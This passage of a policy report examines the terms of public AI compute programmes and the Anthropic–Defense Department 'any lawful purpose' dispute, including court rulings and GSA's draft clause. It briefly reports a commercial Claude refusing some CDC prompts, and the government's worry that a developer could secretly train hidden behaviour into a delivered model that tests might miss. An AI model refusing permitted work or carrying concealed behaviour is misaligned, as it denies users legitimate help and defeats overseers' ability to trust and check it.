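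The terms, written when AISI was called the Frontier Model Taskforce, also state that none of its use of Isambard-AI "will flow through to commercial outcomes". Read literally, the clause might forbid AISI from testing an unreleased model on the machine if the developer then used the results to fix a fault before selling it. The drafters probably wanted to prevent hidden subsidies and were not thinking of safety tests, but a developer's lawyers would want the point settled before they let the company's model onto the machine.

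### The Genesis Mission

President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The White House order that created it, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Trump launches Genesis AI science drive*, the mission builds on the National AI Research Resource.

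The order leaves the conditions for firms to the Secretary of Energy. He must write policies on who owns, licenses and sells the intellectual property, including inventions from experiments run by AI. He must also set rules for vetting partners and protecting trade secrets. The order gives deadlines for several other tasks, such as 60 days to list scientific challenges, but none for these policies.

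Twenty-four organisations signed memorandums of understanding with the Department of Energy anyway, 24 days after the order. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Amazon's cloud business and the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Intel among them. Meta is the most obvious absence. The department describes the signatories as "interested in collaborating" and says each had either responded to a request for information or already had a relevant project with it.

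These signatures are weak evidence that the firms accept the government's conditions, because the order had left the main ones unwritten. As with the CAISI testing agreements, a firm that dislikes the eventual terms can probably withdraw. *Launching the Genesis Mission*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, warns of demanding terms, including expensive data and cybersecurity obligations and limits on ownership of intellectual property. It suggests that businesses decide early what they will not negotiate.

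The large AI companies mostly joined as suppliers. PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science* reports that Google DeepMind promised scientists at all 17 of the department's laboratories early access to its science models. Amazon presented itself as an infrastructure provider. OpenAI, which had already installed its models at some of the laboratories, told FedScoop that it wanted more researchers to use them. Suppliers gain influential users and possibly future sales.

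Firms that supply models are taking part in a scientific programme, but not in safety research. The order names six priority fields for the mission, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, but not AI safety. The department has since formed a wider consortium and announced 26 scientific challenges, according to the University of Washington's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026).

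The Secretary's first annual report on the mission is due by 24 November 2026 and must cover the scope and results of its partnerships with companies. The report could show which of the 24 signatories have contributed anything, but it goes to the president, and the order does not require the department to publish it.

### The terms side by side

The programmes differ most in whether they let companies use the time for commercial work. A dash marks a term left out of the comparison.

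| | Energy Department supercomputers | US National AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI | EU AI Factories | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers and firms worldwide | US researchers and some small firms | Universities, non-profits and public bodies | Start-ups and small firms, among others | Partners that pass vetting |
| Price | Free if open, full cost if confidential | Free | Free, with no commercial use | Free for small firms' innovation projects | Not set in the order |
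| Duty to publish | Yes, for free work | – | Yes | – | Not set in the order |
| Rights in results | User may keep title; conditions depend on the agreement | – | Belong to whoever produces them | – | Policy left to the Secretary |
| Reporting | Quarterly, or at the end of the project | – | University reports to its funder | – | Secretary reports yearly to the president |
| Firms taking part | Some named, no total | Donors named | No count | No count | 24 signatories, including a non-profit |
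| Safety projects | No count | No count | No count | No count | No count |

### What secrecy costs a small company

Suppose a company with ten employees tests whether AI agents hide their mistakes, and its next study needs 50,000 GPU-hours. It could run the study openly on a public machine, pay for confidential time on the same machine, or rent GPUs from a commercial cloud.

INCITE charges "full cost recovery" for confidential work, but its guidance gives no hourly rate, so the example assumes $2 per GPU-hour for confidential public time. It assumes $3 per GPU-hour for cloud time, though actual cloud prices vary with the chip and the length of the contract. It also assumes that applying for public time and writing the reports costs $10,000.

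| | Free and open | Paid and confidential | Commercial cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $0 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Application and reports | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Total | $10,000 | $110,000 | $150,000 |
| Results | Public | Mostly secret | Secret |
| Start | After review | After review and advance payment | Within days |

Confidentiality costs this company $100,000. The company never needs to pay more than $140,000 extra for it, because renting from the cloud would be cheaper if the government charged more than $2.80 per GPU-hour.

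Whether secrecy is worth $100,000 depends on what the company would lose by publishing. Suppose the study could help it win a contract worth $400,000 in profit, but publishing might let a rival win the contract instead. The company should pay for secrecy if it thinks the chance of losing the contract this way is above 25%. If the chance is lower, it should publish and take the free computing time.

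The company could also divide the study. If it used 40,000 GPU-hours to test openly available models and published those results, it would need only 10,000 confidential GPU-hours for its customers' models. Confidentiality would then cost $20,000 and require a second agreement.

The free time may be hard to get. Each Frontier node has four GPUs, so the study needs 12,500 node-hours, 2.5% of the smallest award INCITE expected to make. The company would have to apply for discretionary time instead. Because Frontier uses AMD chips, the company might also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's first. If that took an engineer two months at $15,000 a month, using the free time would cost the company $40,000.

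In Europe, the study would only just fit within the middle route for companies. At €3 per GPU-hour, the computing time would be worth €150,000, half the limit for the general state-aid exemption. On Isambard-AI, the company could not keep the study secret, even if it offered to pay.

### Who takes free time

The example helps explain why free computing time appeals mainly to small firms and non-profits. A saving of $140,000 could pay a junior researcher for a year at a ten-person company, but, like a safety grant, it would matter little to a frontier developer.

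Developers of the most advanced AI models also have little need for public machines. The Frontier supercomputer has about 37,600 GPUs. The largest private AI clusters have several times as many, and their chips are better suited to training current models. A developer that moved an unreleased model to a public laboratory would take on a security risk to get computing power it already has.

Their absence from the lists of users is therefore poor evidence that the publication rule keeps them away. They would probably stay away even if the government let them keep everything secret. In the formula for a firm's decision, *V* is close to zero for them, so the conditions hardly affect the result.

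The conditions could matter much more for companies between these extremes, such as an evaluation firm with 50 employees that works for several developers. It needs more computing time than it can easily afford, but its customers are unlikely to let it publish tests of unreleased models. Free time that requires publication may therefore be useless to it, even though the firm is the kind of outside expert a safety programme would want.

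Nobody can yet tell how many such firms there are or what they do instead. None of these programmes seems to publish the share of its computing hours that goes to companies working on AI safety.

The Department of Energy could answer part of this question at little cost. Every company that uses its supercomputers has to choose between open and confidential terms, so the department could publish the number of companies and hours under each, and the price it charged. If it then cut the price of confidential time at only one of its centres, it could see whether more firms signed up there.

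## The "any lawful purpose" condition in US government AI contracts

In this case, US agencies were buying AI models, not funding safety research. It is relevant because frontier developers responded publicly to the government's condition, which they rarely do. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how its models could be used, and the department moved to exclude it from military work. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies can use, asked for a similar right, then narrowed its request after companies commented.

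### The contract and the demand

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company a two-year "other transaction" agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work.

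Military users already had more freedom than commercial customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department knew about both limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

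On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Under an "other transaction" agreement, officials could still have negotiated patents, data and accounting, but they were now formally required to keep the disputed term.

### The reasons each side gave

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law offers little protection against them. The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

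Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" when he met Anthropic on 24 February, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later gave an example, saying Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of its limits.

Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy. Michael's objection still has some force, because if a supplier bans a use but allows exceptions, someone has to grant them, and an officer may not have time to ask during an operation.

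Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during fighting. The evidence before Lin contradicted this. Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the department has it, and it cannot see what military users ask. The company had no technical way to enforce its usage policy and relied on the department to keep its word.

The government's lawyers then emphasised a different risk, that Anthropic might secretly train unwanted behaviour into a model before delivering it. This is more plausible, because developers do train models to refuse some requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it, and Lin noted that officials had not explained why those tests would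 miss hidden behaviour. No test can completely rule out such behaviour, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

### The penalty for refusing

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that allows the department to exclude a supplier whose products might compromise its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

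Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, using two laws. A day later Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here", so the two sides were still negotiating after the penalty had begun.

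The government was threatening Anthropic with losses far larger than the contract's value. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if fully applied, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the $200 million it could have earned at most under the contract. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was taking in $200 million in little more than a day.

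The formula for a firm's decision assumes that a firm that declines simply goes without the support. Here refusal had a cost of its own. If *R* is the expected penalty for refusing, a firm accepts when

*V* + *R* > *C* + *p* × *L*

A large *R* can make a firm accept terms it would otherwise reject, so its signature is weaker evidence that it finds them reasonable. Anthropic refused despite the threat. It may have doubted that Hegseth would carry out the threat, since the government had never treated an American company this way, or it may have thought that giving up the limits would harm it more than the threatened action.

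Anthropic gave its estimate while asking a court for protection, so it had a reason to choose a high figure. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen since the dispute. Lin answered that her temporary order had prevented much of the harm from 26 March onward, but she was relying on a sworn estimate, with no measured loss. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions.

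### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal with the Defense Department within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, which suggests that they accepted use for any lawful purpose without argument.

OpenAI's later account of its contracts is hard to reconcile with the "any lawful purpose" condition. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes an 8 July statement in which OpenAI said its defence contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two closely resemble the limits Anthropic would not drop.

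The contracts may differ in wording. A clause that bans surveillance only where it is already illegal would allow the department any lawful use, whereas Anthropic wanted to rule out some lawful uses. It also matters who decides whether a use breaks the ban, and OpenAI did not specify this in its summary. In a memo to his staff at the time, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

The department may also have been willing to accept limits from a company that was not criticising it in public. This fits Lin's conclusion that officials were punishing Anthropic more for its public statements than for its position in the negotiations. OpenAI may also have won better terms between February and July. If its limits do exclude lawful uses, the condition was more negotiable than Hegseth's ultimatum implied.

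Other technology companies mostly supported Anthropic through trade associations. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a joint brief from four associations, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed another brief in their personal capacity. Companies can oppose a condition through a collective brief without risking their own contracts.

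### The court rulings

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The results differ:

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
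| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Practical effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on all business with military contractors | Lets the department remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' defence work |

According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not on its motives. They also had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the other law. The two courts disagree about retaliation, but their readings of the two laws are compatible.

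Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the law as aimed at hostile actors who use deception, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly.

Henderson also said that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit that the department considers unreasonable could count as a supply chain risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes the same objection and warns of uncertainty for technology firms that want to work with the military. CCIA represents technology companies and had backed Anthropic in court, so it is an interested party. Its warning is a prediction and names no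 firm that has stayed away because of the ruling.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

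For now, the Defense Department can bar Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it, while other agencies may use the model. The status of the $200 million agreement is less clear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but the government's lawyers argued in California that the company's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

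### Whether the dispute affected safety testing

There is no direct evidence that Anthropic or the government cut back safety testing because of the dispute, but two of the agencies that reacted to Trump's order matter for testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, paused work it was funding that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. Lin does not say whether any of that work concerned safety. Offices in the Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI, removed Anthropic's products from their systems in early March.

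Cooperation appears to have continued afterward. In April Anthropic briefed officials from several agencies on a new model, Mythos, before releasing it outside the company. It then gave government partners access and paid for work to secure critical software. According to news reports cited by Lin, the NSA had begun using Mythos, even though the NSA is part of the department that had just declared Anthropic a risk. In May CAISI announced its renegotiated agreement with Anthropic.

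Lin's temporary order was in force by then, so these events don't show how the two sides would have behaved under the full ban. Anthropic could also have kept its agreement with CAISI but given testers less time or less information, which would be harder to see. To detect that, a researcher would need to know when testers received each model before and after February 2026, and how many of that model's safeguards Anthropic had removed for them.

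### The GSA clause

GSA published its first draft of the clause on 6 March, a week after Trump's order. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, a law firm's guide for contractors, compares that draft with the revised version of 17 June.

| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Government licence | Irrevocable and free, "for any lawful Government purpose" | Irrevocable and free, but only for the work defined in the contract or order |
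| What the licence covers | The AI system | The commercially available features needed for that work |
| Foreign technology | American AI systems only | No systems that foreign governments control, or that foreign adversaries develop or run |
| Political neutrality | No favouring of "ideological dogmas", with diversity policies as an example | No favouring of "ideological dogmas", without the example |

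The change to the licence matters most for a developer that limits how its models are used. Under the March wording, a developer that sold a model for processing tax forms would also have licensed it for lawful surveillance. Under the June wording, an agency that wanted to use the model for surveillance would have to write that use into a contract, and the developer could turn down that contract while keeping its others.

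The June draft still requires a lot of paperwork. Contractors must report any incident affecting government data within 72 hours and then send daily updates. They must also give 30 days' notice of important changes to a model and disclose whether anyone has modified it to comply with foreign rules. The revision reduced *p* × *L*, the expected loss from an open-ended right, but these requirements keep *C* substantial.

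GSA made these changes after receiving comments from industry, which is reasonable evidence that the comments helped bring them about. But Lin had also blocked the ban on Anthropic between the two drafts, which may have made officials more cautious about broad demands. Or GSA could have begun with a demand it expected to reduce. The June text was a proposal, open for comment until 3 August, and would bind contractors only if GSA made it final.

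### How far this applies to research programmes

Companies got a better draft from GSA by bargaining together, while Anthropic bargained alone and accepted exclusion from defence work when the talks failed. A small firm seeking a research grant could not easily do either. Anthropic's defence agreement was potentially worth more than 300 times the average Alignment Project award. A start-up that tried to negotiate could spend a good part of such an award on lawyers. AISI also has so many applicants that it could easily replace one that objected to the terms.

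The lesson applies better to testing unreleased models, because the government cannot get them from another supplier. But the condition is different there, since Anthropic can waive its terms of service for a test and still refuse to waive them for a weapon.

Penalties for refusal are also less likely in research, where a company that turns down a safety grant normally loses only the grant. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared sudden exclusion like Anthropic's, and a developer that sells to the government might have the same fear when considering a testing agreement. So far the evidence shows that contractors are worried, but not that firms are leaving safety programmes.

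Research funders could still copy GSA's practice of publishing draft terms for comment before finalising them. A company's lawyer would probably have spotted the overly broad licence in the UK's model grant agreement during a comment period, and DSIT could have corrected it before any applicant had to decide whether to sign.
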